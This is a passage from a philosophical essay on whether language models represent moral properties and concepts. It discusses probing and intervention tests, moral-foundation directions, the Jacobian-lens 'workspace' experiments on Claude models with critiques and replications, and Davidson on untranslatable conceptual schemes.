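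A sceptic might reply that the table is approximate and puts similar inputs into the same bucket. For example, a translation program could put the unfamiliar word "kitty" with "kitten" because they share letters. Yetman answers that such buckets already represent features of the input.

This is a good argument against the look-up table, but it doesn't settle the moral case. A square on an Othello board is either occupied or empty, so researchers know what an internal record of the board should match. They have no comparable standard for an internal record of who is exploiting whom. Yetman also leaves open whether models represent the world or only text. The sceptic could therefore be right about a particular moral direction even if wrong about language models in general.

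### Harding's three criteria

In "Operationalizing representation in natural language processing" (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property. As Yetman presents them, they apply to one task at a time:

1. Information: the pattern of activations carries information about the property.
2. Use: the model uses that information to perform the task.
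3. Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

A probe tests whether an activation carries information, and an intervention tests whether the model uses that information. According to Williams, Harding uses interventions to make the criterion of use measurable. Moral framing is readable in Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz's text-prediction model, but the model doesn't use it, so it would meet the criterion of information and fail the criterion of use.

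Testing for misrepresentation requires a more specific intervention. The experimenters leave the son's message unchanged but set the activation to the value it has for an ordinary house move. If the model relies on this state to detect whether anyone is taking advantage of the mother, it should now mistakenly write the note that would suit an ordinary move. A garbled or merely blunter reply would suggest that the change had done some other damage. Errors that occur without any intervention are also informative. If the mother planned the move but the activation is high anyway, the model's reply should contain the questions that would have been right if she hadn't planned it.

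Yetman rejects the third criterion, that a representation must be capable of being wrong, because accuracy and success don't always go together. A map of Toronto that shows only the highways correctly is as good as a perfect map for a driver who keeps to the highways. Someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost.

The maps show that a representation's accuracy can't explain success or failure without an account of how the system uses the representation. But the highway map is a bad map of Toronto only because a map can misrepresent Toronto. If nothing would count as the direction misrepresenting the mother, it has no accuracy condition, and there is nothing for the four views to differ on.

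Yetman has a better objection to tying representation to a single task. A representation should help explain behaviour across many tasks, just as a map of Toronto should help its owner get from anywhere in the city to anywhere else. A direction that affected only a model's answers to a questionnaire would be weak evidence that the model represents anything moral when it writes a letter.

### Why a successful probe is not enough

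Given several thousand activation values and enough labelled examples, a probe may learn to compute a property that the model itself never computed. Researchers can check for this with a control task. For example, they might assign every verb at random to group A or group B and train the same kind of probe to recover the groups from the activations. The groups are arbitrary, so the model shouldn't represent them, and the probe's score shows how much it can learn by itself. A probe for wrongness should score much higher than this control probe.

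Stories about wrongs also differ from other stories in ways that have little to do with morality. They contain words like "stole" and "screamed" more often, and they tend to end badly. *Moral Association Graph* recounts how earlier researchers used BERT's representations of actions such as killing and helping to build a scale from wrong to right, and scored other phrases by their similarity to it. Such a scale might measure how people judge actions, or only how pleasant the words are.

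To tell these apart, researchers can write stories that describe a wrong without using the words usually associated with it, or that use those words when nothing wrong happens. Liga, Yu and Magnini did something similar when they varied whether the word "morally" appeared. Researchers can also compare languages. *The Straight and Narrow* (2026) used probes in English and Chinese and found that the two languages partly share moral representations in the middle layers. The probes therefore can't have relied entirely on particular English words, though they might still have relied on vocabulary for harm that both languages have.

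Interventions have confounds too, because moral answers are easy to change. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". An intervention that changes a model's verdicts no more than relabelling does is very weak evidence that the activation represents anything moral.

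### An invented probe for wrongness

This experiment and its numbers are invented. Researchers train a probe on middle-layer activations to distinguish stories that contain a wrongful act from those that don't. They then run five tests.

| Test | Result | What the result licenses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 new stories of the same kind, half with a wrongful act | 90% correct | The activations carry information about something that accompanies wrongness in these stories |
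| Control task with randomly grouped verbs | 62% correct | Learning arbitrary labels for words doesn't explain the 90% |
| 200 stories that all contain harmful words, half of them harmless | 58% correct | The probe relies mostly on the harmful words |
| Remove the probe's direction while the model judges 200 wrongful acts | Verdicts of "wrong" fall from 90% to 69% | Something along this direction affects the verdicts |
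| Make changes of the same size along 100 random directions | Average fall of 2 points, largest fall 6 | General damage doesn't explain the 21-point fall |

In one harmless story, an actor stabs a colleague with a rubber knife. In another, a surgeon cuts a patient open to save her life. The probe labelled 88 of the 100 wrongful stories as wrong, but also 72 of the 100 harmless ones, so it classified 58% of the stories correctly. That is barely better than chance, since guessing would score between 43% and 57% in about 95 out of 100 such tests. The mutual information between the probe's output and wrongness fell from about 0.53 bits in the first test to 0.03 in this one, if the errors in the first test were evenly divided.

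The model itself may still be able to tell the difference. Suppose that, when asked, it judged only 12 of the 100 harmless stories to be morally wrong. Then it was right about at least 60 of the 72 stories that the probe got wrong, so it must have used some other information. The researchers should look for that information by training a new probe on stories of both kinds.

The size of the random changes matters because of the geometry. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost any activation, so removing it takes away almost nothing. Compared with that, any direction that the model uses at all would look important. If v is the probe's direction and u a random one, both of length one, a fairer comparison is

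h′ = h − |h · v| u

which moves the activation exactly as far as removing v would.

Random directions are still an easy comparison to beat. A direction trained only to detect harmful words would be a harder one. If removing that direction brought the verdicts down to 70%, the most likely explanation would be that the model treats harmful words as evidence of wrongdoing, as people sensibly do. But the probe's direction would then meet the criteria of information and use for harmful language, not for wrongness. Its high value for the surgeon would be accurate, because the story does contain harmful words.

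### Moral directions in real models

Karami, Zandi and Hatami (2025), in *Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models*, compared several mid-sized models with the human brain using Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They could read these foundations from the models' activations, most accurately in the middle layers. Activations in the same layers also predicted how wrong people judged actions to be.

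Karami and colleagues used representational similarity analysis to compare the models with the brain. They measured how similar a model's activations were for each pair of inputs, did the same for the activity in a brain region, and compared the two sets of similarities. The middle layers matched the posterior cingulate cortex best, a region towards the back of the brain. The researchers conclude that models and people share a "computational substrate for moral evaluation".

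That conclusion is too strong, because reading foundations from activations, comparing similarities and predicting judgments all measure association, which bears only on Harding's criterion of information. Murphy (2026) argues more generally in *No country for old linguists* that a match between a model and a brain can constrain hypotheses about a mechanism but can't identify the mechanism.

A match with the posterior cingulate is also weak evidence that an activation represents anything moral. According to UC Santa Barbara, this was one of several regions whose activity distinguished moral violations from breaches of convention when researchers scanned 64 people. But it is also active when people remember their past or let their minds wander, so the match might have more to do with imagining a scene than with judging it.

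Other comparisons with the brain suggest which controls matter. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) mentions earlier work in which even untrained models showed some similarity to brain data, so trained models should be compared with an untrained network rather than with zero. *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* reports that BERT and two related models did not match the brain significantly better after fine-tuning on moral judgments, on brain scans of people making such judgments, or on both. Vocabulary may also account for some of the similarity. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) describes an fMRI study suggesting that models and people organise meaning quite differently when it depends on word order, as in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". A moral judgment about the house also depends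 on who is doing what to whom, in this case who is evicting whom.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* offers better evidence because it includes interventions. It studies seven pairs of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. One model in each pair was trained only to predict text, and the other was also trained to follow instructions. The study uses about 200 short scenarios for each foundation and, as a control, a similar set about breaches of social convention. It finds a direction for each foundation by subtracting average activations, then tests the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation and that were not used to find the directions.

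In the text-prediction models, all 35 combinations of model and foundation showed some separation, with labelled posts and comparison texts 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations apart. This meets the criterion of information, but in some cases only just. The chance that a randomly chosen labelled post lies further along the direction than a comparison text was at least 0.55, where guessing would give 0.50. The researchers took each distance from the layer that separated the texts best, so the distances are larger than a typical layer would give. In the smaller Llama model, labelled posts fell on the wrong side of the control in a third of the layers on average, though instruction training reduced this to 4%.

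To test whether the models use these directions, the researchers pushed activations along each one while the models filled in a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 cases, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the push. Answers to questions about politics and other values also shifted, largely as moral psychology would predict. The directions can therefore change what a model says about morality, but these results don't establish whether a model relies on them when nobody is pushing. Removing a direction tests this more directly than adding it. The "care" direction might also represent suffering as a topic, which would make questions about suffering seem more important. The finer features that made up "care" in one model fit this reading, since they separated physical suffering from emotional distress.

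None of this settles whether the directions can misrepresent. A Reddit post on the wrong side of the "loyalty" direction looks like an error, but it is one only if the direction represents what the people who labelled the posts meant by loyalty. If the direction represents talk about families and teams, its value for that post may be accurate. Training might help decide what the directions represent. They existed before instruction training, which strengthened "care" in the smaller Llama model and weakened all five foundations in the smallest Qwen model. On the function-based account, researchers would have to find out what instruction training reinforced the "care" direction for tracking.

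Other researchers have found much less. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) describes probes that tried to predict a full profile of how people categorise a case morally, as ten numbers. The measure of success was

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (total variation in the human scores)

so 1 is perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than giving every case the average score. The best model reached 0.26 overall and 0.34 for care and harm, the easiest foundation. Vices were generally easier to read than virtues, as one might expect if the probes depended on words for harm. Li, Teng and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*, are more pessimistic still. They compared 23 models with 251,000 vectors built from a collection of everyday social norms, and argue that models compress distinct moral concepts together.

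These results are less contradictory than they look, because a direction can separate two large groups of posts on average and still be a poor guide to any single post. The son's message is a single case, and an R² of 0.26 leaves about three quarters of the variation in people's judgments unexplained. A model whose internal states tracked those judgments no better than this would often miss what is wrong with a request like his. But the figure measures only what a linear probe can recover, and a model that judges such requests well may be using information that the probe missed.

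## Whether models use internal states as concepts are used

A model may use a piece of information for only one narrow task, whereas people use concepts for many. Someone who has the concept of a spider can count a spider's legs, compare it with an ant and think about spiders when none is present. The most direct evidence on whether language models use any of their internal states in this way comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026. Working mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, they replaced one concept with another in the model's activations and checked which answers changed.

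### The Jacobian lens step by step

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures what a small change to an activation would make the model more likely to output. A very small change to the activation h at layer ℓ and position t passes through the later layers and changes the final-layer activation at each position t′ from t onward. The Jacobian, ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, is a table of numbers that records how strongly each entry of the final activation responds to each entry of h.

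One Jacobian describes what happens in one prompt, where the activation may lead to a word for reasons peculiar to that text. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged over all positions and over a thousand prompts similar to the text that models train on:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

Let W_U be the matrix with which the model turns its final activation into scores for tokens. Multiplying by J_ℓ first makes it possible to use W_U on an activation from the middle of the network:

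lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into positive values that sum to one. The readout consists of the highest-scoring tokens. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout in the middle layers includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ, which assumes that every layer represents a concept in the same way. The two methods agree near the end of the network, but the logit lens finds less in earlier layers.

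Each row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ is a direction in activation space that belongs to one token, and these rows are the J-lens vectors. The J-space consists of every activation that one can build from a few of them:

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k, with every aᵢ at least zero

The researchers usually set k at 25 or less, because about 25 vectors are typically active at once. The limit is essential because there are more tokens than dimensions, so without it the J-lens vectors might be enough to build any activation. The limit also explains why the J-space is not a linear subspace, since the sum of two activations in it may need more than k vectors.

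Readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they largely match the next token. Gurnee and colleagues call the layers in between a workspace, a term from a theory of consciousness on which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. Whether models are conscious is a separate question, but broadcasting is relevant to whether they have concepts, because a concept has to be available for more than one use.

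In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that the lens favours, roughly, directions along which a small change grows strongly and coherently as it passes through the network. When they altered a task in ways that changed a feature's coherence, the lens's response changed as their theory predicted. They take no position on whether such directions form a workspace.

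### Exchanging two concepts

To exchange "spider" for "ant", experimenters first work out how much of each J-lens vector the activation contains. If V is the matrix whose two columns are the vectors, these amounts are

c = V†h

where V† is the pseudoinverse of V, which allows for any overlap between the two vectors. They then exchange the two amounts and leave everything else in place:

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

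where σ(c) is c with its two entries in reverse order. With invented numbers, if the activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 units of "ant", then

h′ = h − 2.5 v_spider + 2.5 v_ant

After the researchers made this exchange at every position in the prompt about webs, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. This is more informative than the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, because the model used a fact about ants to answer the question instead of starting to talk about ants.

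### One concept in sixteen questions

A stricter test uses the same exchange with different questions. The researchers asked the model for France's capital, main language or continent, and replaced "France" with "China" in the same way each time. If later parts of the model all read the country from one shared representation, the answers should be China's capital, language and continent, and in this example they were.

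The full test covered four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), with four items and four questions in each. Four items allow twelve ordered pairs, so the sixteen questions gave 192 trials. A trial succeeded only if the answer that suited the new item became the model's most probable next token. This happened in 76 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) when the researchers doubled the strength of the exchange.

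Chance would produce almost no successes, since the right answer has to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary. But the test should work nearly every time if the model has a single reusable state for each concept and the lens finds it exactly. Failures were most common where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. Countries had the strongest presence and gave the best results, while number words had the weakest and did poorly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for the poor results with number words. The model may calculate with small numbers somewhere outside the J-space, or it may represent them there in a way that the vectors for number words don't match. The first would mean that the model's number concepts are less widely available than its country concepts, and the second would mean that the lens is at fault.

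The test varies both the object and what the model has to say about it, as in Evans's two series of thoughts, so it is a fair first test of recombination. However, the experimenters changed the country inside the network but changed the question by writing a different prompt. The results are therefore evidence that "China" can take the place of "France" in several thoughts, but they provide little evidence about whether the model has an equally reusable state for "the capital of".

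### Steps that the model doesn't write down

To answer the question about webs, the model has to get from webs to spiders before it can get to eight legs. On 50 factual questions with one such intermediate step, replacing the intermediate concept with another of the same kind produced the answer that fit the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

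The "spider" vector might already contain a little of the answer "8", and the "ant" vector a little of "6", in which case exchanging them would change the answer directly, without any inference. Gurnee and colleagues compared exchanging the intermediate concepts with exchanging the answers themselves. If exchanging the concepts worked only because their vectors contained parts of the answers, both exchanges should take effect at the same depth. The exchange of concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model represents "spider" before it represents "8".

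Planning works similarly. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 ended its couplet with "the coming fight". The lens showed "fight" before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead, so the planned last word also determined the adjective before it. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the results 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readout in the order the calculation requires.

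An earlier check was whether the house-case direction works when nothing in the text prompts it. In the closest test, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the top entry in the readout was "orange". When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence, the readout contained "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones. Telling the model to ignore a concept also made the concept appear, though less often, much as people told not to think of a white bear end up thinking of one. The model can therefore keep a concept active during unrelated work, but it controls this imperfectly. The instruction had just mentioned citrus fruits, so this is still far from planning on the model's own initiative.

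### The same fact used in two ways

In other experiments, the researchers looked for tasks in which a model uses a fact without relying on the J-space. In one, Sonnet 4.5 read a short passage and was given one of several tasks that depended on the passage's language. The researchers replaced the name of that language with the name of another throughout the question. In a second experiment, the model read a passage with a fixed line width, and the researchers replaced every number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties.

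| Task | Normal answer | After the exchange | Name or number in the readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish | French | yes |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo | yes |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour | yes |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text | yes |
| Say whether the passage changes language, after researchers insert a French sentence | Yes | Yes | yes |
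| Say how many characters a line has | 46 | 65 | yes, at 20 positions |
| Give the first letter of that number | F | S | yes, at more than 20 positions |
| Continue the text and break the line at the right width | right width | same width | no |

Across eight passages, answers that named the language or drew an inference from it changed to match the exchange on essentially every trial, while answers in the other two tasks hardly changed. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all four tasks, so finding a word with the lens doesn't show that the model is using it for the task at hand. In the other experiment, across eleven passages, number words appeared when the model had to report the length or work out its first letter, but were almost entirely absent when it only had to break the line.

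A test of grammar gave a similar result. The researchers asked the model for either the next word or its part of speech, then showed it a passage that called for an adjective. When the model was asked for the next word, it correctly chose "unacceptable", but no word for "adjective" appeared in the readout. When it was asked for the part of speech, such words appeared at three positions in the same passage.

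The explainer *J-Space* interprets the language experiment as evidence that the model has at least two routes for using the same fact, one for routine language processing and another for report and flexible reasoning. That is probably right, but the first route needn't contain a separate representation of the fact that the passage is Spanish. The exchange affected only the question, so the model still had the Spanish text and could continue it by following the preceding words, without representing which language they belong to. The line lengths are stronger evidence for two representations, because the model can't copy the length of a line from any one word and has to keep count somehow.

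*Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't*, an informal follow-up on the open model Llama-3.3-70B, comes closer to comparing the same content in two formats. It split the vector for a concept such as secrecy into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, then injected each separately. The model never named the concept from the outside part, but a separate decoder trained to describe activations in words identified the concept from that part almost perfectly. Like a probe, the decoder can't show that the model would ever have used the information.

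Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the mood of a text, find an answer in a passage and judge whether a sentence was grammatical. It did much worse at analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets and questions with an unstated intermediate step. Under the heaviest removal, it did far worse on these tasks than the smaller Haiku 4.5. Its performance on school mathematics problems dropped less when it could write out its working, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

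In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) responded to these findings at Anthropic's invitation. One contributor, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, explains why a model might keep only some information in a shared form. After the name "Michael Jordan", the text could turn to his sport, his city or something else, so the model retrieves several facts at once. Many later processes may need "basketball", and it is efficient if they can all use it in the same form. A shared form has no such advantage for information that only one process needs, which would usually include the length of a line.

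### How close this comes to the philosophers' distinction

The character count resembles perceptual states as defenders of nonconceptual content describe them. It tracks the length of the line well enough to guide the line break, without any number word in the J-space. Sonnet 4.5 plainly has number concepts, as the vision scientist has the concept of a zero-crossing, but it doesn't seem to use them when it breaks a line. When someone asks for the number, the information becomes available in a form the model can state and reason from. This is close to Evans's account of how the senses supply information to thought.

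McDowell's test for conceptual content is whether the subject could take the content up in thought. The length of the line seems to be conceptual all along by this test, since a question is enough to bring it into the J-space. To decide between the two descriptions, researchers would have to find out whether the model can reason with the count as it is or has to convert it first. Swapping the numbers showed that there are two vehicles, because changing one didn't affect the line break. But two vehicles can share a content, as when a speedometer and a sentence both give a car's speed. The experiment therefore supports a difference between states more clearly than a difference between kinds of content.

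The likeness is even weaker in the house case. Every concept in these tests has a name, and the basic lens was unlikely to find one without a name because each of its vectors belongs to a token. Even for things with names, the match between vectors and concepts is loose. After the model had read only "shark", the readout also contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean". After the model had read a few animals from a list of 80 words, the readout contained nearly all the words on the list, including ones the model hadn't reached yet. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped to develop the workspace theory, suggest that 25 active vectors may represent different aspects of only a few ideas. If so, a concept without a name might appear in the readout as a group of related words, but a vague association would appear the same way.

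None of the exchanges concerned morality, either. Everyone agrees that China's capital is Beijing, so the researchers knew which answer to expect, but there is no agreed result for exchanging "betrayal" for "tactlessness". The model should stop thinking that the son may owe his mother the house, but it might still suggest that he apologise. A model's moral responses may also be so well practised that they bypass the J-space, as continuing a Spanish passage does. Someone who agrees with Dreyfus about expertise would expect the best moral responses to bypass it.

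A state can also be available everywhere in a system without satisfying the Generality Constraint. A hospital fire alarm reaches every room, and nurses, porters and surgeons each respond in their own way, but the alarm has no part that means "fire" and could combine with another part to mean "no fire" or "fire in the kitchen". The swap between France and China comes closer to satisfying the constraint, because the new item fits into the old questions. But it doesn't test whether the model keeps track of who has which property. "Mother", "son", "proud" and "dependent" could all be active in the J-space whether the mother or the son was the dependent one. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long point out that a model may represent a dog that does something separately from a dog that has something done to it. A lens with vectors for single tokens could easily miss that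 difference, and the house case depends on the same kind of difference.

### Whether the method guarantees the result

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks the workspace finding is close to trivial. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, he argues that the researchers picked out internal states by their tendency to produce words and then treated the ability to report them as a discovery. He doesn't see how a reportable state could fail to take part in reasoning and generalisation. He also cites the researchers' remark that the simpler logit lens finds much of the same structure, and takes this to show that both methods measure little more than reportability.

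His objection is strong against the experiments on report, but Brandom's parrot, which reports red things and infers nothing, is a counterexample to the claim about reasoning. A lens built to detect dispositions to say words might have found states like the parrot's, which made the model say "spider" but had no effect on its answer about the number of legs. If swapping "Spanish" for "French" had turned the continuation into French, that would have fit the lens's definition equally well. Butlin and colleagues likewise say that nobody could have predicted this set of effects from the method alone.

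They do think the method may account for one of the findings. Gurnee and colleagues report that the components that process each token separately amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. But the lens picks out directions with large effects on the output, so it isn't surprising that they also have large effects inside the network. Ostrow and colleagues make this point more precise with a theory on which the lens favours changes that grow. The objection doesn't apply to the exchanges, because they depend on which answer the model gives, and a merely powerful direction wouldn't reliably change the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo.

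Hoel also objects to the line between the workspace and the last few layers, whose readouts mostly match the next token. He argues that without this line, the workspace would just be whatever the model is about to say. The researchers themselves call their judgment "somewhat post-hoc". Dehaene and Naccache describe another experiment that gives some independent reason to distinguish earlier layers from later ones. Sonnet 4.5 read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from later layers made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Removing it from earlier layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different country. The vector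 therefore promotes saying the word in later layers but helps the model avoid it in earlier ones. But both sets of layers lay within the supposed workspace, so the result doesn't establish where the workspace ends.

### A set of concepts or a connected system

Butlin and colleagues distinguish several claims that the word "workspace" can cover. They think the evidence is strong for the weakest claim, that some representations in these models are available for report and flexible use. A stronger claim is that those representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that determine what enters it and what it affects. Butlin and colleagues see signs of a stream but aren't convinced. The strongest claim adds the specialised modules of the original theory, and Gurnee and colleagues themselves don't claim to have evidence for these.

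The difference between a set and a stream matters for concepts. To illustrate a mere set, Butlin and colleagues imagine a model in which some representations are available because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, with little influence between the two groups. This model would have many flexible states but still fail the Generality Constraint, because it couldn't combine an idea from one group with an idea from the other.

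Some evidence favours a more connected system. Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1% of attention heads in the middle layers that best pass J-lens vectors between tokens. In the worst-affected layers, only 67% of the top 25 words stayed in the readout, compared with 86% after switching off the same number of random heads. The model's most probable next token changed at only 5% of positions. These heads therefore seem to serve the J-space in particular. Butlin and colleagues reply that the heads were chosen by their average scores, so each might carry only a fragment of the J-space.

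The same commentators suggest that the contents of the J-space are "cognitive and conceptualised" because the model can put them into words. They contrast these contents with pleasure and pain, since thinking that something is bad doesn't itself feel bad. If noticing a wrong requires a feeling, the J-space would be a poor place to look for it. But a description in words doesn't by itself show that a content is conceptual. The lens describes everything it finds in words because it can only produce words, and a thermometer that displays "warm" has no concept of warmth. The exchanges are better evidence that some of these contents are conceptual.

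### Committing to one interpretation

Dehaene and Naccache asked for a test of what they call ignition. When people see something at the edge of visibility, brain activity tends to settle suddenly into seeing it or not seeing it, rather than staying halfway. In response, Gurnee and colleagues fed the model a blend of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". The input was

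(1 − α)e_B + αe_A

where e_A and e_B are the lists of numbers with which the network begins processing the two names, and α runs from 0 to 1. They used sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as α increased. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country until α reached a threshold and then jumped to the other.

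Hoel considers it unremarkable that a model eventually commits to one reading of an ambiguous input, and as evidence about consciousness it may be. But commitment matters for the question of concepts, because judging that the sister wants to visit Chile excludes judging that the same word means Peru. The representation is graded in the early layers and later becomes closer to all-or-nothing. Dehaene and Naccache also note that a few words usually stand far above the rest in a readout, as one would expect if a continuous system were imitating discrete symbols. Neither result has much to do with how symbols combine, and the representation of a moral property such as how vulnerable someone is might properly stay graded.

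### Results on other models

Nanda and two junior researchers repeated parts of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights anyone can download. Nanda was persuaded that models have a working memory for intermediate results, which the lens approximates, but he gives no strong opinion on the comparison with a global workspace. He also warns that the vectors contain errors, which matter more when researchers use the vectors to change an activation than when they only read it.

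His results were mixed. Exchanging words slightly changed the model's reports in the expected direction. Instructions to hold something in mind had moderate success, and the tests with several languages worked well. The experiments on rhyme and arithmetic failed, perhaps because the model was weaker or the replication contained mistakes.

The factual questions with an unspoken step are the most important case for recombination. The exchange at first seemed to work on Qwen, though weakly, but closer examination showed that exchanging the answers always worked better than exchanging the intermediate concepts. Nanda had already considered that a model might answer such questions without the intermediate step. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a general "Frenchness" in the question with the request for a capital and get Paris without first inferring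 France. He thinks the difference in depth rules this out for Claude, but he could not rule it out for Qwen on his questions, which may have been too easy. The evidence that a model reasons through an unspoken concept is therefore considerably better for Anthropic's models than for Qwen.

The replication also made a new finding using Qwen's single tokens for short Chinese phrases, which let the lens detect things that take several words to say in English. Tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared after sentences whose genre was unclear, such as a line about a drummer boy that looked like prose until it broke off like a line of verse. Words for "song" and "poem" followed. When the researchers pushed activations away from the "what does it mean" tokens, the model recognised fewer puns. It normally recognised the joke in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but after the push it praised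 the nutritional value of eggs. Nanda calls these results preliminary. Removing the tokens' directions, rather than pushing against them, had little effect, and the push may simply have damaged the model. If the finding holds up, whether the lens detects a state depends partly on which phrases happen to have their own token.

Results from open models also raise doubts about whether layers divide into distinct blocks. In Sonnet 4.5, the geometry of the J-lens vectors falls into an early, a middle and a late block. Hoel cites another person's analysis of a range of open models that shows no such sharp blocks, though he says he doesn't want to rely on it heavily. Nanda's team found blocks in Qwen, but they were less clean, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle. Gurnee and colleagues had already noted that the transitions are more gradual in some models and that sampling only some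 of the layers makes them look sharper. A model without neat blocks could still reuse its concepts freely, so these doubts affect the claim that models have a workspace more than the claim that they recombine concepts.

### An exchange for the house case

The formula for exchanging two vectors works even if neither belongs to a word. Researchers could put the house-case direction in one column of V and a direction for ordinary house moves, found in the same way, in the other. They could then make the same exchange each time they ask the model what the mother stands to lose, what a solicitor should ask the son, and how his sister will react to the news. They could also have the model continue the son's message in his cheerful voice.

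If the first three answers changed to fit an ordinary move while the continuation stayed the same, the direction would be working much as "Spanish" does, supplying a fact about the situation for any question that depended on it. If the exchange changed only how cautiously the model wrote, the direction would be more like the count of characters when the model breaks a line. It would guide one practised response well but would not be used for anything else in the model.

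## Whether a model can hold content that words do not express

Researchers could replace the house-case direction with another without having a word for it, but they would still need some way to say what they had replaced. They might find an English phrase for it, or someone might coin a word. Failing that, they could point to the mother, the apprentice and the woman who moved abroad. The direction would have content that nobody could express only if all of these failed.

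### Degrees of expressibility

| Means of expression | Example | What the listener needs |
|---|---|---|
| One existing word | "spider" | the word |
| A phrase | "the number of characters so far in this line" | the words and a grasp of how they combine |
| A new word | a name for what the mother and the apprentice have in common | a definition, or enough examples to learn it |
| Examples alone | "cases like these three" | an eye for the same likeness |
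| Nothing | a content that no description or example would get across | no help is possible |

Before English had the word "gaslighting", people could describe the behaviour in a sentence or two, or retell the play the word comes from. The word made the behaviour quicker to mention and easier to think about in new settings, such as an office. The lack of a word for a content is therefore weak evidence that language cannot express it.

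Whether content can be put into words also depends on which system is describing it. In Llama-3.3-70B, the separate decoder could describe part of a concept's vector that the model itself never reported.

People can express any activation in a trivial sense by reading out its thousands of numbers. But the numbers describe only the vehicle, the internal state that carries the content, so someone who memorized them all would still not know what the activation represented.

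### Davidson on untranslatable schemes

Davidson argued in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) that the last row of the table makes no sense if it covers everything a creature thinks. His target was the idea that other thinkers might have concepts so foreign that we could translate nothing they said. In outline:

1. Concepts go with language, so a wholly foreign set of concepts would be a language that we could not translate at all.
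2. To recognise an activity as speech, we have to find out what the speakers mean and believe.
3. We can do this only by matching their sentences with ours, on the assumption that they are right about most things, and this is already translation.
4. So any evidence that we couldn't translate an activity at all would also be evidence that it wasn't speech.

Davidson rejected the idea that the foreign sentences could be true even if we could never translate them. He thought we cannot grasp truth apart from translation, because we understand it through statements such as "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white", which use a sentence of our own to say what the quoted sentence says.

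Davidson's argument is weakest where it moves from what we could recognise to what could exist. A nine-year-old can't translate a textbook on quantum theory into anything she understands, but the textbook still has meaning. Davidson could fairly reply that she might learn the subject later, but then expressibility depends on what someone could learn rather than on the words she has now.

Davidson's argument is also about speech, and an activation is not an utterance. Researchers can show, without translating anything, that an activation carries information and that the model uses it. They need to interpret the activation only if they claim that it could be wrong, and they can do so without finding a word for its content, by sorting cases into those where the activation is right and those where it is wrong. If nobody could sort the cases this way, there would be little reason to think that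 the activation had content, and to that extent Davidson's argument applies to activations too.

Davidson treated partial failures of translation differently. In his example, a ketch sails past and your companion calls it a yawl. The two sailing boats differ in where the smaller mast stands, so he may have misjudged the mast's position, or he may use the word "yawl" differently from you. You can make sense of either possibility because you agree about so much else, but Davidson thought there was no sharp line between differing in beliefs and differing in concepts.

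A language model that writes fluent English could at most be a case of partial failure of translation. If the house-case direction also responded to a man selling his dead father's love letters, the model might be treating the sale as taking advantage of the father's trust, or the direction might represent something wider than researchers had supposed. Davidson's point about the yawl suggests that the evidence may never fully separate these two explanations. A concept that has no name would therefore be hard to identify, though a model could still have one.

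### The part of a concept that a model reports

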